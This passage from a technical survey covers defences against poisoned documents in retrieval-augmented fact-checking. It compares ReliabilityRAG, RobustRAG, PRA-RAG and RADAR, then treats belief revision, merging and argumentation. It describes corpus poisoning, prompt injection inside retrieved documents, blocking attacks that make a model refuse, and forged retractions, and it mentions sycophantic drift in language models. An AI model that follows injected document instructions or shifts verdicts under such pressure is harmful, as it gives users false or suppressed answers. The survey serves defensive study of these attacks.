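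The theorem requires a very low false-link rate. With 20 documents, four of them planted, and μ = ¼, the rate must be below 1.6 percent, while the model may miss up to about 25 percent of the real contradictions. With 100 documents, 20 of them planted, the false-link limit falls to 0.3 percent. A real NLI model's error rate does not fall as the collection grows, so the theorem does not show that a given model becomes safer with more documents.

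Shen and colleagues simulated small document collections, generating 5,000 random graphs for each setting, with a false-link rate of 5 percent and a missed-link rate of 20 or 40 percent. Planted documents almost never got into a largest set until there were about three of them among 10 documents, or seven among 20.

These limits count only documents that answer the question, and search results contain few of those. In the researchers' data, on average, 19 to 31 percent of the documents for a question contained the true answer word for word. If only three of ten results are honest documents with an answer, one planted document makes up a quarter of the relevant evidence, which is more than the theorem allows. In the recall example, it makes up a third.

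The independence assumption is also doubtful, and the simulations rely on it too. An adversary who finds a wording that the NLI model doesn't recognise as a contradiction may avoid being flagged as contradicting any of the honest documents.

### RobustRAG

RobustRAG, the main earlier system of this kind, counts votes instead of looking for contradictions. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a language model answers from each passage separately. The system then extracts keywords from the answers, counting each keyword at most once per answer. It drops rare keywords, and the model writes a final answer from the rest without seeing any passage.

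The aim is a certificate, a proof that the answer to a particular question stays correct whatever an adversary puts into a limited number of passages. In the simplest case, multiple-choice questions, k′ planted passages cannot change the result if the winning answer leads by more than k′ votes among the genuine passages. The recall leads by two votes to none among the genuine passages, so one planted passage cannot overturn it, but two could create a tie.

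For free text, the certification program sorts keywords into those that always survive, those that never do, and those whose survival the adversary controls. It then tries every combination of the third group and records the worst answer. A second version of RobustRAG works on one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each possible next token, it adds up the probabilities the model assigns after reading each passage. One passage can add at most 1 to a token's total, so the adversary again cannot overturn a large enough lead.

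The certificate covered 71 percent of the multiple-choice questions with Mistral-7B as the model and ten passages, one of which the adversary controlled. The keyword version, which gave short free-text answers to questions from RealtimeQA, a news quiz dataset, answered 71 percent correctly without an attack, but the certificate covered only 38 percent.

This gap is probably due in part to the small number of relevant passages. With the settings used for short answers, a keyword is kept if it appears in at least three answers or at least a fifth of them. So when five or fewer passages give an answer, a keyword from a single planted passage is kept. In the recall example, the final model would receive keywords from both sides.

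### Accuracy with one planted document

Shen and colleagues compared ReliabilityRAG with ordinary RAG and the keyword version of RobustRAG. The table shows the percentage of 100 RealtimeQA questions that each system answered correctly using ten documents per question, first without an attack and then with one false document as the first or tenth search result.

| Model | Method | No attack | False document 1st | False document 10th |
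|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Ordinary RAG | 64 | 43 | 17 |
| Mistral-7B | RobustRAG | 56 | 53 | 55 |
| Mistral-7B | ReliabilityRAG | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Ordinary RAG | 64 | 51 | 42 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RobustRAG | 65 | 61 | 60 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | ReliabilityRAG | 70 | 67 | 68 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Ordinary RAG | 77 | 45 | 55 |
| GPT-4o-mini | RobustRAG | 71 | 67 | 68 |
| GPT-4o-mini | ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 70 | 76 |

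Both defences clearly beat ordinary RAG under attack. With only 100 questions, a gap of three points between the defences means little, but ReliabilityRAG also did better on 500 questions from the Natural Questions dataset, where it scored 64.2 percent against RobustRAG's 58.0 with GPT-4o-mini and the false document first. Its advantage was larger for written biographies, probably because RobustRAG's final step keeps only keywords. On TriviaQA, however, with GPT-4o-mini and the false document first, the two defences tied at 60.4 percent, behind the 66.4 percent of AstuteRAG, which also uses information the model learned in training.

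A separate team, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), ran the same kind of test on a newer model, DeepSeek, and confirmed the main result in *RADAR*. When the false document came first among ten, ordinary RAG scored 38 percent, RobustRAG 62 and ReliabilityRAG 70. With 50 documents, however, RobustRAG scored 67 percent and ReliabilityRAG 64.

Chen and colleagues also built a harder test from questions whose answers change over time, with new false documents arriving at each step. ReliabilityRAG's accuracy was 70.6 percent without an attack and 53.9 percent when the false document ranked first. RADAR, their own system, scored 63.6 percent under the same attack. It replaces the search for a largest consistent set with a minimum cut, a calculation that divides the documents into those to keep and those to drop with the lowest total penalty. The penalty for dropping a document rises when other documents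 agree with it, and the penalty for keeping it rises when they contradict it. The calculation is exact and fast even for many documents, but the set it keeps can contain contradictions.

One experiment raises doubts about how much of ReliabilityRAG's protection comes from the contradiction graph. Shen and colleagues reversed each of the NLI model's decisions with a fixed probability. At a probability of one half, the graph's links are random, so they carry no information about which documents disagree. The experiment used Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA and tested prompt injection, an attack in which a document contains instructions that hijack the language model.

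| Method | Injection in 1st result | Injection in 10th result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 49% | 12% |
| ReliabilityRAG, random links | 55% | 51% |
| ReliabilityRAG, normal links | 68% | 60% |

When the injection was in the tenth result, random links gave 39 of the 48 points that ReliabilityRAG gained over ordinary RAG, so most of the benefit there must come from other parts of the procedure. It probably comes from removing documents that don't answer the question and keeping only a few of the rest, favoring those ranked higher. The graph mattered more when the injection was in the top result. Shen and colleagues did not report this test for documents that simply state a falsehood, so it is unclear how much the graph contributes in that case.

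### PRA-RAG

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) looks for a majority without checking for contradictions. It retrieves eight passages and forms all 56 possible groups of three. It represents each group by an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It then finds the smallest ball that is centred on one group and contains more than half of the groups. It uses a weighted average of that central group's passage embeddings as the evidence.

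The method's guarantee requires most groups to be free of planted passages. With one planted passage among eight, 35 of the 56 groups of three are clean, so the guarantee holds. With two, only 20 are clean, and it no longer applies. Larger groups are more likely to include a planted passage, which makes a clean majority harder to reach. Tan and colleagues also tested 20 passages with four planted, where fewer than half of the groups of three are clean. The attack still succeeded at most 2 percent of the time with groups of that size, so the method can work outside its guarantee.

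The guarantee limits the angle by which planted passages can shift the embedding of the chosen group, but it does not cover the answer. In the main experiments with Mistral-7B, this limit was between 1.21 and 1.55 radians under attack, or about 69 to 89 degrees. Two embeddings at 90 degrees have no similarity by this measure, so the limit rules out very little. The conclusion that the chosen group is clean depends on the paper's further assumption that groups with a planted passage are clearly separated from the clean ones. That may hold for elaborate attack texts, but Source 3 differs from Source 1 by little more than the word "not", and embeddings of such sentences are often close together.

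The measured results are much better than the guarantee. The table shows accuracy when an attacker plants one of eight passages, with the attack's success rate in brackets.

| Model | Method | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Ordinary RAG | 26% (46%) | 33% (18%) | 17% (48%) |
| Mistral-7B | RobustRAG | 66% (9%) | 66% (12%) | 56% (24%) |
| Mistral-7B | PRA-RAG | 62% (1%) | 63% (1%) | 37% (3%) |
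| Vicuna-7B | Ordinary RAG | 31% (45%) | 35% (33%) | 23% (43%) |
| Vicuna-7B | RobustRAG | 40% (8%) | 40% (7%) | 31% (10%) |
| Vicuna-7B | PRA-RAG | 49% (1%) | 68% (1%) | 49% (0%) |

PRA-RAG almost never gives the answer that the adversary wanted, but with Mistral-7B it gives fewer correct answers than RobustRAG. The difference is largest on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage. A verifier that changes its verdict less often under attack may therefore still fail to confirm true claims.

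### Adversaries who only want to block

Shen and colleagues assume that the adversary wants a specific answer, such as a recommendation of its own product. This assumption supports their claim that the NLI model can find planted documents, because a document that promotes a different answer must contradict the honest ones. But an adversary who only wants to suppress a recall warning doesn't need to contradict the honest documents. It could plant one saying that the reports about the batch are still unconfirmed. An NLI model might well label "unconfirmed" neutral towards "yes", and the document would then join Sources 1 and 2 in the largest set. The final model would receive all three and might not confirm the recall.

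In the closest experiment, Shen and colleagues planted an instruction to answer "A or B", where A is correct and B is false, and tested it with Mistral-7B and the sampling version of their system. The NLI model rarely classifies "A or B" as contradicting A. When the instruction was in the top search result, it entered the selected set for 72.4 percent of questions, compared with 61.4 percent for an instruction to answer B. Accuracy was still slightly higher, at 57.8 percent compared with 55.2 percent, because a model that saw both "A or B" and "A" often chose A. This is encouraging, but the wording was designed to introduce a false answer, and a text written to create doubt could do more damage.

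ReliabilityRAG stops crude blocking attacks. The filter used in its experiments removes a planted document if the model answers "I don't know" after reading that document alone. But the filter tests the answers the model gives from each document alone, then passes on the full text of the documents it keeps. An adversary could write a document that gives the right answer by itself but tells the model to refuse whenever other documents are present. RobustRAG prevents this attack by passing on only keywords, and RADAR's version for changing evidence passes on only short answers.

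RobustRAG's certificate also covers blocking attacks, in which planted text is meant to make the system refuse to answer. The certificate holds for any content in the planted passage, and a refusal counts as a wrong answer. This protection applies only to questions RobustRAG can certify, such as the 38 percent of short-answer questions in the Mistral-7B test. PRA-RAG has no such certificate, but Tan and colleagues tested it against a blocking attack that used one planted document. With GPT-5-mini, accuracy fell by 4 to 8 percentage points, depending on the dataset.

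All these systems judge the retrieved documents mainly by comparing them with one another. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) criticises such defences for not checking values against an external, authoritative table, and for usually being tested only against a fixed attacker. For the recall, that table could be the drug regulator's list. *ShieldRAG* (2026) describes an easier way to get more evidence, which is to search again for each candidate answer. A verifier could run separate searches for "recalled" and "not recalled" when the first results conflict. This would help if honest reports outnumber planted ones in the wider collection, but not if the adversary has also prepared for the second search.

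## Belief revision and belief merging

The rules for choosing consistent subsets assume that the verifier has all its evidence before it starts. If a document arrives after the verifier has reached its conclusions, the verifier must decide which of them to keep. Belief revision is the theory of how to make that decision. Belief merging is the related problem of combining several sources at once, when none of them has priority for arriving last.

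### Expansion, contraction and revision

Logicians call the standard theory AGM, after the initials of its founders, Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985), in *On the logic of theory change*. It represents a reasoner's beliefs as a set K that already contains everything that follows from it. This is an idealisation, because no real system draws every consequence of what it accepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes three ways to change K in response to a statement s:

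- Expansion, K + s, adds s and everything that then follows, and removes nothing.
- Contraction, K ÷ s, removes s, along with enough other beliefs that s no longer follows.
- Revision, K ∗ s, adds s and removes whatever would make the result inconsistent.

Expansion leads to explosion if s contradicts K. Revision avoids this by first contracting K by not-s and then expanding the result by s, so K ∗ s = (K ÷ not-s) + s.

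To contract a belief set K by a sentence s, Alchourrón and colleagues take the maximal subsets of K that do not entail s. A selection function picks the best of these, and the result is the intersection of the selected subsets. Their construction resembles Rescher and Manor's preferred subsets, but it starts from a consistent set and removes one chosen belief.

Revisions built this way are exactly those that satisfy six postulates. Cn(X) stands for everything that follows from X.

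| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ∗ s = Cn(K ∗ s) | The new set contains all its own consequences. |
| Success | s ∈ K ∗ s | The reasoner accepts the new statement. |
| Inclusion | K ∗ s ⊆ K + s | Revision adds nothing that expansion would not add. |
| Vacuity | If not-s ∉ K, then K ∗ s = K + s | If s does not contradict K, nothing has to go. |
| Consistency | If s is consistent, so is K ∗ s | A revision never introduces a contradiction unless s is one. |
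| Extensionality | If s and t are equivalent, K ∗ s = K ∗ t | Wording makes no difference. |

### When Source 3 arrives last

Suppose the verifier has read the four honest sources and believes that the maker recalled the batch (r), that shops withdrew it (w) and that it comes from Ohio (p). It then reads the planted Source 3, which reports not-r. Success requires the verifier to believe not-r, and Consistency requires it to give up r. The number of earlier reports of the recall, here two, does not affect this result.

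The postulates say much less about the other claims. An equivalent way to describe revision uses the sixteen valuations of r, w, p and b (the maker is bankrupt). Eight of them make r false. The verifier may keep any non-empty selection of those eight, and it believes whatever is true in all the ones it keeps. Three reasonable-sounding policies give three different results:

| Policy | r | w | p | b |
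|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all eight valuations | refuted | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| Keep those that change the fewest letters | refuted | supported | supported | undecided |
| Keep the sources' own statements where possible | refuted | undecided | supported | undecided |

The top row discards the undisputed verdict on the batch's origin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that AGM allows this, because none of the postulates protects beliefs unrelated to the new statement. The postulates would even allow a verifier to keep a single valuation in which the maker is bankrupt. Inclusion does not prevent this, since K + not-r contains every statement. A verifier that satisfies all six postulates can therefore still draw an unrelated conclusion from a contradiction, though not every conclusion. Later work added a postulate that divides beliefs into groups sharing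 no letters and leaves the unaffected groups alone. Here, everything in K follows from the separate beliefs r, w and p, so each forms its own group. Denying the recall therefore could not disturb p, but it could not disturb w either, so the result would be the middle row.

In the middle row, the verifier still believes that shops withdrew the batch, even though it has given up its only reason for thinking so, the recall. In the bottom row, it avoids this by revising a belief base, a list of the statements it accepted directly. The base contains r, r → w and p, so removing r leaves the other two, and w disappears because it was only inferred from r. This is the most sensible result for a verifier that has decided to believe Source 3.

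Belief bases also avoid a problem with Recovery, a postulate for contraction under which removing a belief and then adding it back restores everything that was lost. In the encyclopedia's example, a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. The reader then discovers the book is a novel and gives up the belief that Cleopatra had any children. If a reliable source later confirms that Cleopatra had a child, Recovery restores the belief that she had both a son and a daughter. In a verifier, details from a discredited document could return in the same way once a reliable source confirmed a much vaguer claim.

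### Which beliefs go first

When a new statement conflicts with several beliefs jointly, the verifier needs an order in which to give them up. AGM calls this order entrenchment, and the reasoner gives up less entrenched beliefs more readily. The order must satisfy certain conditions. For instance, if s entails t, then s cannot be more entrenched than t, because nobody can give up t and keep s. Gärdenfors suggested that general laws should usually be more entrenched than single facts, since laws explain more.

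That advice lets an adversary flip the verdict on the recall with a document that does not mention the recall. If the adversary plants not-w, the claim that shops did not withdraw the batch, instead of not-r, the verifier must give up either r or the rule r → w. Following Gärdenfors, it keeps the rule and gives up r. The rule and not-w together entail not-r, so the verifier concludes that there was no recall. If r were more entrenched than the rule, the verifier would instead conclude that shops had ignored a recall, and if the two were equally entrenched, it would be undecided about r.

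### Whoever speaks last

Under Success, the verdict depends on the order of arrival. If Source 3 comes first and Source 1 last, the verifier ends up believing that the recall happened. AGM describes only a single change, so it doesn't specify how one revision should affect the next. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed a widely discussed set of extra postulates, including the rule that if t contradicts s, then revising by s and then by t gives the same result as revising by t alone. Under this rule, the verifier returns to exactly its original beliefs when another honest report of the recall arrives after Source 3. The adversary can then publish another denial, and the cycle can repeat indefinitely.

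It makes sense to accept the newest statement if the world has changed, for example when a manufacturer lifts a recall. Belief revision theorists call this updating and distinguish it from revision, in which the reasoner learns more about an unchanged situation. The success postulate, which requires the reasoner to accept the newer statement, is much harder to defend when both statements are about the same date. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it the most controversial of the six postulates.

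### Refusing the new statement

*A Survey of non-Prioritized Belief Revision* (Hansson, 1999) reviews several forms of belief revision in which new information gets no special priority for being new. One of them, semi-revision, adds the new statement to a belief base and then restores consistency by removing either that statement or some of the old ones, whichever are less valuable.

*Credibility Limited Revision* (Hansson, Fermé and colleagues, 2001) separates the decision to accept a statement from the revision itself. If a statement s belongs to an assumed set C of credible statements, the reasoner revises K by s as AGM prescribes. Otherwise, K stays the same. If not-r is outside C, Source 3 has no effect and all three verdicts remain.

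The verifier's owner therefore has to know in advance which statements are credible. That is feasible for wild claims, such as that the maker recalled a billion batches, but "the maker did not recall the batch" is an ordinary sentence. If C contains both r and not-r, the verifier again accepts whichever it heard last. If C contains only r, the verifier also rejects a genuine correction from the maker. Under this definition, credibility depends only on what a statement asserts, so the verifier treats an anonymous denial the same as an official one.

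A practical way to define C is to list core beliefs and count a statement as credible unless they entail its denial. A verifier might add r to the core after checking the drug regulator's list. It would then refuse not-r. To refuse not-w as well, it would also need the rule r → w in the core, because neither r nor the rule entails w alone. As with da Costa's consistency marks, the protection depends on how well the verifier checks statements before adding them to the core. If the adversary's claim gets into the core first, the verifier will refuse the honest reports.

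### Trust in the source's expertise

A verifier can instead judge the statement by who made it. *Trust as a Precursor to Belief Revision* (Booth and Hunter, 2018) begins with a doctor who diagnoses a patient's throat infection and adds that the jewel in the patient's necklace is not a diamond. A sensible patient believes the diagnosis and ignores the remark about the jewel.

Their model represents trust as a partition, a division of all possible states into cells. Two states share a cell if the listener doesn't trust the speaker to tell them apart. The doctor's partition has two cells, one for states in which the patient is sick and one for states in which the patient is not. Each cell includes states in which the jewel is a diamond and states in which it isn't. When the doctor reports something, the patient finds every cell that contains a state fitting the report, and weakens the report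 to the claim that the true state is in one of those cells. "Sick, and not a diamond" becomes "sick". The patient then revises their beliefs by this weaker statement, using ordinary AGM revision.

Suppose a verifier believes that a batch comes from Ohio and that the maker recalled it, and a trade directory states that the batch comes from Texas and was not recalled. If the verifier trusts the directory only about factories, it will give up the belief about Ohio and keep the belief about the recall. If it trusts the directory about nothing, all states of the world are in one cell and its beliefs stay the same. If it trusts the directory about everything, each state of the world has its own cell and the result is ordinary AGM revision, including Success.

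This method needs a partition for every source before that source reports anything. *A System for Updating Trust and Performing Belief Revision* (Hunter and Tadey, 2023) describes a tool that builds up trust from the accuracy of past reports. The basic model also has no degrees of trust and does not settle disputes between trusted sources. An earlier version, Hunter and Booth's *Trust-Sensitive Belief Revision*, handles several sources by using distances between states to represent how strongly the verifier trusts each source, so that the verifier believes the most trusted reports.

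Expertise also doesn't guarantee honesty, so a verifier that trusts a source to know about recalls will believe the source's lies about them, as well as any forgery it attributes to that source. Booth and Hunter show that sources can sometimes gain by passing on misleading information. In the recall example, this could happen if the verifier trusts a retailer about sales but not about recalls, and holds the rule r → w more firmly than r. The verifier will ignore the retailer's statement that there was no recall. But if the retailer falsely reports that shops kept selling the batch, the verifier will accept not-w and infer not-r.

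### Merging several sources

Merging treats the sources as a group, so the most recent one gets no priority. In *Logic Based Merging*, Konieczny and Pino Pérez (2011) review this work, much of which builds on postulates they set out in 2002. The result must satisfy integrity constraints, which are statements that no source can override, such as physical laws. It must also be consistent whenever the constraints are. If the sources agree with one another and with the constraints, merging combines everything. When two sources are merged and both respect the constraints, the result must not favour one over the other.

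Most operators that satisfy these postulates use distances. Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2007), in *The Strategy-Proofness Landscape of Merging*, describe the calculation:

1. Measure the distance between two valuations. The Hamming distance is the number of letters on which they differ. The drastic distance is 0 if they are identical and 1 otherwise.
2. Take a valuation's distance from a source to be its distance from the nearest valuation that makes the source's statement true.
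3. Combine a valuation's distances from all the sources into one number, for instance by adding them or by taking the largest.
4. Among the valuations that meet the constraints, keep those with the lowest number. The merged result entails whatever is true in all of them.

For the five sources about the recall, every distance is 0 or 1, so Hamming and drastic distance give the same figures. The letter b is left out because no source mentions it.

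| r, w, p | Source 1 (r) | Source 2 (r) | Source 3 (not-r) | Source 4 (r → w) | Source 5 (p) | Sum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true, true, true | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | **1** | 1 |
| true, true, false | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| true, false, true | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| true, false, false | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| false, true, true | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| false, true, false | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
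| false, false, true | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| false, false, false | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The sum selects only the top row, so the verifier supports r, w and p and remains undecided about b. Sources 1 and 3 cannot both be satisfied, so the maximum is 1 for every valuation and all eight tie. The verifier can then conclude nothing, not even that the batch comes from Ohio. The maximum suits groups that want to leave no member badly dissatisfied, but in a verifier it lets a single planted contradiction block every conclusion, as stopping would.

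A refinement called leximax breaks such ties by comparing the largest distances first, then the second largest, and so on. Here it also selects the top row, because that row has a single 1 and every other row has at least two.

The choice of constraints matters if the adversary plants not-w instead of not-r. With Source 4 as an ordinary source, two valuations tie under the sum. In one, shops withdrew the batch, which contradicts the planted document. In the other, they ignored the recall, which contradicts the rule. The verifier therefore supports r and p but is undecided about w. If its owner makes the rule a constraint, this excludes the second valuation, and the verifier supports w again. The owner needs good grounds for the rule, because no evidence can override a constraint.

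Adding distances is a majority method. Such methods satisfy Konieczny and Pino Pérez's postulate that any group of sources prevails if it is repeated often enough. Two more planted denials would therefore reverse the result for r, as they would under the largest-subset rule.

### Sources that lie

Merging assumes that sources report what they believe. Everaere and colleagues examined whether a source can get a better result by misreporting its beliefs when it knows the merging operator and what all the other sources will report. They call an operator strategy-proof if no source can ever gain this way.

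Their example is about goals, but the mathematics is the same. Three friends are planning a holiday:

- Marie would accept a short holiday at home, a short one in the mountains, or a long one that includes both mountains and seaside.
- Alain would accept a short holiday in the mountains or a long one at the seaside.
- Pierre would accept a short holiday at home or a long one at the seaside.

Summing Hamming distances leaves three plans tied: short at home, short in the mountains, and long at the seaside. Marie doesn't want the third, but it differs by one letter from her own plan for a long holiday, so her distance from it is only 1. If she pretends to reject every long holiday, that distance rises to 2 and the unwanted plan loses. With the drastic distance, her lie would achieve nothing, because all the plans she doesn't want count as equally far from her wishes.

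To apply this to a planted document, take the adversary's "belief" to be the claim it wants the verifier to accept. Two of the paper's measures of a source's satisfaction then correspond closely to the adversary's aims. Under the strong measure, the source is satisfied only if the merged result entails its claim, which is a flipped verdict. Under the weak measure, it is enough that the merged result does not contradict the claim, so a blocked verdict also counts. The results for the main operators are:

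| Merging method | Can lying help to flip? | Can lying help to block? |
|---|---|---|
| Drastic distance, combined in any way | no | no |
| Hamming distance, sum | yes, with exceptions | yes, with exceptions |
| Hamming distance, leximax | yes, with one narrow exception | yes |
| What follows from every maximal consistent subset | no | no |
| What follows from every largest consistent subset of separate statements | yes | yes |
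| The same, with each source kept or dropped as a whole | no | no |

The Hamming sum has two exceptions. One is when two sources are merged without constraints, and the other is when the liar's true belief leaves only one valuation open. Leximax has an exception only when all three conditions hold together, namely two sources, no constraints and a liar with such a belief.

The last two rows show a drawback of splitting documents into separate claims, which otherwise protects verdicts such as p. A single document can deny the recall in three differently worded claims, such as "there was no recall", "there was no recall and the batch comes from Ohio", and "there was no recall, or the batch was both recalled and not recalled". If each counts as a separate statement, they outnumber the two reports of the recall. Keeping or dropping each source as a whole prevents this repetition from having any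 effect. This method is equivalent to summing drastic distances.

These lies work by overstating what a source believes. Everaere and colleagues prove that, with any of the distance-based operators, no source can gain by claiming to believe less than it does. With the sum, if any lie can succeed on either measure, so can one that fully specifies a single valuation. A verifier using Hamming distance therefore has some reason to be wary of documents that make claims on many points at once.

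Strategy-proofness means only that the adversary can do no better than to state its claim plainly, and that may be enough. With drastic distance and the maximum, no lie helps, but Source 3 can block every verdict by denying the recall. The theorems also assume that each source gives one report, so they do not cover an adversary who plants several documents. Finally, they depend on what satisfies the adversary. If it also values results close to its claim, measured by the number of letters that differ, neither drastic nor Hamming distance is strategy-proof under the sum or leximax, even with two sources that each describe a single valuation.

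### When merging finds the truth

A fair summary of the sources can still be false. Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2010) asked which operators find the true state of the world given enough sources, in *The Epistemic View of Belief Merging*. They started from Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Under this theorem, if jurors answer a yes-or-no question independently and each is right with the same probability above one half, the chance that the majority is right approaches 1 as the jury grows.

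Sources are often less specific than jurors, because a report may leave several possibilities open. Everaere and colleagues count a source as reliable if it is more likely to include the true state among its possibilities than to include any particular false one. A reliable source can therefore miss the truth more than half of the time. They assume that all sources have the same probabilities and that, given the true state, the reports are independent. The merging operator that adds drastic distances selects the state that the most sources allow. Under these assumptions, the probability that this state is the true one approaches 1 as the number of sources grows.

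Adding Hamming distances can fail to find the truth even when the sources are reliable in the required sense. Suppose the maker recalled the batch (r), shops withdrew it (w) and it does not come from Ohio (not p). Forty percent of the sources report exactly that, 30 percent get only the recall right, and 30 percent get only the withdrawal right. The Hamming sum selects r, w and p, a combination that no source reported, because a majority supports each letter separately. If sources made independent mistakes about each letter, voting letter by letter could work well. *Belief Merging Operators as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, a later paper by the same researchers, treats each source as a noisy signal of the truth, so the best guess depends on the kind of noise.

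The number of sources needed to identify the truth depends on how much more often they include the true state than a false one. In simulations with seven propositional variables (128 possible states), each source included the true state 90 percent of the time. When it included each false state 60 percent of the time, 40 sources were enough to identify the truth in more than 90 percent of runs. At 80 percent, it took 230 sources, and at 85 percent, 800, which is more relevant documents than most searches return.

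Independence is the least realistic assumption for a verifier. If Source 2 copied Source 1, they are one observation. Documents planted by the same adversary share their error by design, and they are not reliable in the theorem's sense. Everaere and colleagues note that extensions of Condorcet's theorem relax the assumptions. For example, some require only that the jurors' average reliability exceed one half. An adversary who can publish without limit can push the average below one half, and more documents then make the verifier more certain of a false answer.

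### How well language models revise their conclusions

In many fact-checkers, a language model revises beliefs without explicit postulates or distances. Belief-R, the benchmark introduced in *Belief Revision* (2024), tests whether a model changes a conclusion when new information requires it and keeps the conclusion when it does not. Both must be tested because a model that always changed its conclusion would score well on the half of the questions that require a change.

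Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, apply the same principle to withdrawn evidence. In their simplest task, models read three candidates' scores, a note that candidate B has priority, and a rule that the candidate with priority wins, or the highest scorer if no one has priority. Every model correctly chose B. The researchers then withdrew the note. B was still the correct answer in half of the cases, because B also had the highest score, but not in the other half. They also adapted three existing reasoning benchmarks in this way.

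The table shows average accuracy for ten open-weight models when they answered directly (before the arrow) and when they wrote a brief reason first (after the arrow).

| Task | Before withdrawal (direct) | Answer should stay | Answer should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100% | 46.7% → 74.5% | 93.1% → 91.8% |
| bAbI (tracking events) | 76.1% | 64.5% → 79.8% | 56.4% → 80.1% |
| FOLIO (logical inference) | 63.1% | 30.9% → 53.5% | 81.3% → 80.9% |
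| ProofWriter (logical inference) | 52.7% | 28.6% → 41.2% | 42.3% → 58.4% |

On three of the four tasks, the models were much worse at keeping a justified answer than at changing an unjustified one. They often dropped a conclusion when one reason for it was removed, even though the remaining evidence still supported it. Brief reasoning helped considerably but left many errors. Telling five of the models to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy on the answers they should have kept by only 3.2 percentage points on average. Fine-tuning on a task produced large gains on that task and much smaller, less consistent ones on the others.

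In AGM terms, this tests contraction, because the withdrawal removes a statement without asserting its opposite. It does not show how the models would handle a document like Source 3, but it does suggest another attack on the recall verdict. If an adversary forges a retraction of Source 1, the verdict should remain "supported" because Source 2 still reports the recall, but a model that behaves as these did may drop that verdict. The ten models had at most 32 billion parameters, so stronger ones may do better. A verifier can also delete the withdrawn document and ask again in a new conversation, which avoids relying on the model to disregard what it has read.

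Results also depend on question format. *MuSeToM* (2026) tests belief revision using written cues about what people perceive through six senses. On its questions about changed beliefs, GPT-4o scored 70.2 percent when there were two possible answers and 50.0 percent in a multiple-choice format. GPT-OSS-120B with step-by-step reasoning scored highest in both formats, at 85.5 and 63.8 percent. Guessing would get about half of the two-answer questions right, so scores in that format overstate how well the models revise beliefs.

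A model can also change its answer without new evidence. *BeliefShift* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents that talk to the same user over many sessions, distinguishes revision caused by evidence from sycophantic drift, in which a belief shifts because of the model's own bias. A fact-checker needs to make the same distinction, since an adversary who can talk to the model might change its verdict through persistence, without planting a document.

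## Argumentation semantics

Argumentation keeps track of which conclusions depend on which reports, unlike belief merging, which combines conflicting sources into one consistent result. The verifier turns every report, and every inference from reports, into an argument and records which arguments attack which. It then applies a rule, called a semantics, to decide which arguments to accept.

### Dung's framework

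Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, set out the standard theory. An argumentation framework is a set of arguments with a relation saying which attacks which. The theory ignores the content of the arguments, so it applies equally to lawsuits and search results. Cayrol, Dupin de Saint-Cyr and Lagasquie-Schiex (2014), in *Change in Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, give the main definitions:

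- A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks a member.
- A set defends an argument if it attacks everything that attacks that argument.
- A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- A preferred extension is an admissible set that is not part of any larger admissible set.
- A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it.
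- The grounded extension is the smallest set that contains exactly the arguments it defends.

To find the grounded extension, a program starts with the arguments that nothing attacks, adds the arguments they defend, and repeats this until nothing changes. Every framework has exactly one grounded extension and at least one preferred extension, but it may have no stable extension.

The recall example gives six arguments. Source 4 serves as a rule that links the recall to the withdrawal.

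| Argument | Built from | Conclusion | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Source 1 | r: the maker recalled the batch | N3 |
| R2 | Source 2 | r | N3 |
| N3 | Source 3 (planted) | not-r | R1, R2, W1, W2 |
| W1 | Sources 1 and 4 | w: shops withdrew it | none |
| W2 | Sources 2 and 4 | w | none |
| P5 | Source 5 | p: the batch comes from Ohio | none |

N3 attacks W1 and W2 because both depend on the recall. Nothing attacks P5, and it defends no other argument, so the grounded extension is {P5}. The preferred extensions are {R1, R2, W1, W2, P5} and {N3, P5}, and both are also stable. W1 alone is not admissible because it needs R1 or R2 to defend it against N3, which reflects the withdrawal's dependence on the recall.

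| Claim | Grounded | Every preferred extension | Some preferred extension | Grounded, Source 1 ranked above Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r: the maker recalled the batch | undecided | undecided | conflict | supported |
| w: shops withdrew it | undecided | undecided | supported | supported |
| p: the batch comes from Ohio | supported | supported | supported | supported |
| b: the maker is bankrupt | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided |

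The two preferred extensions match the two maximal consistent subsets of the evidence, so the middle columns repeat the results of the every-subset and some-subset rules. The grounded semantics can accept fewer conclusions than either rule. In the database example with two conflicting recall dates, each preferred extension contains an argument that there was a recall, but the grounded extension contains neither argument.

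The last column uses a ranking of sources. A common convention is to drop an attack if the attacker's source ranks below the source it contradicts. Ranking Source 1 above Source 3 removes N3's attacks on R1 and W1. Nothing now attacks R1, so the grounded extension includes it. R1 defends R2 and W2 by attacking N3, so the verifier supports both r and w even though Source 2 is unranked. Ranking Source 3 first would reverse the verdict on r, as it does under Brewka's rule.

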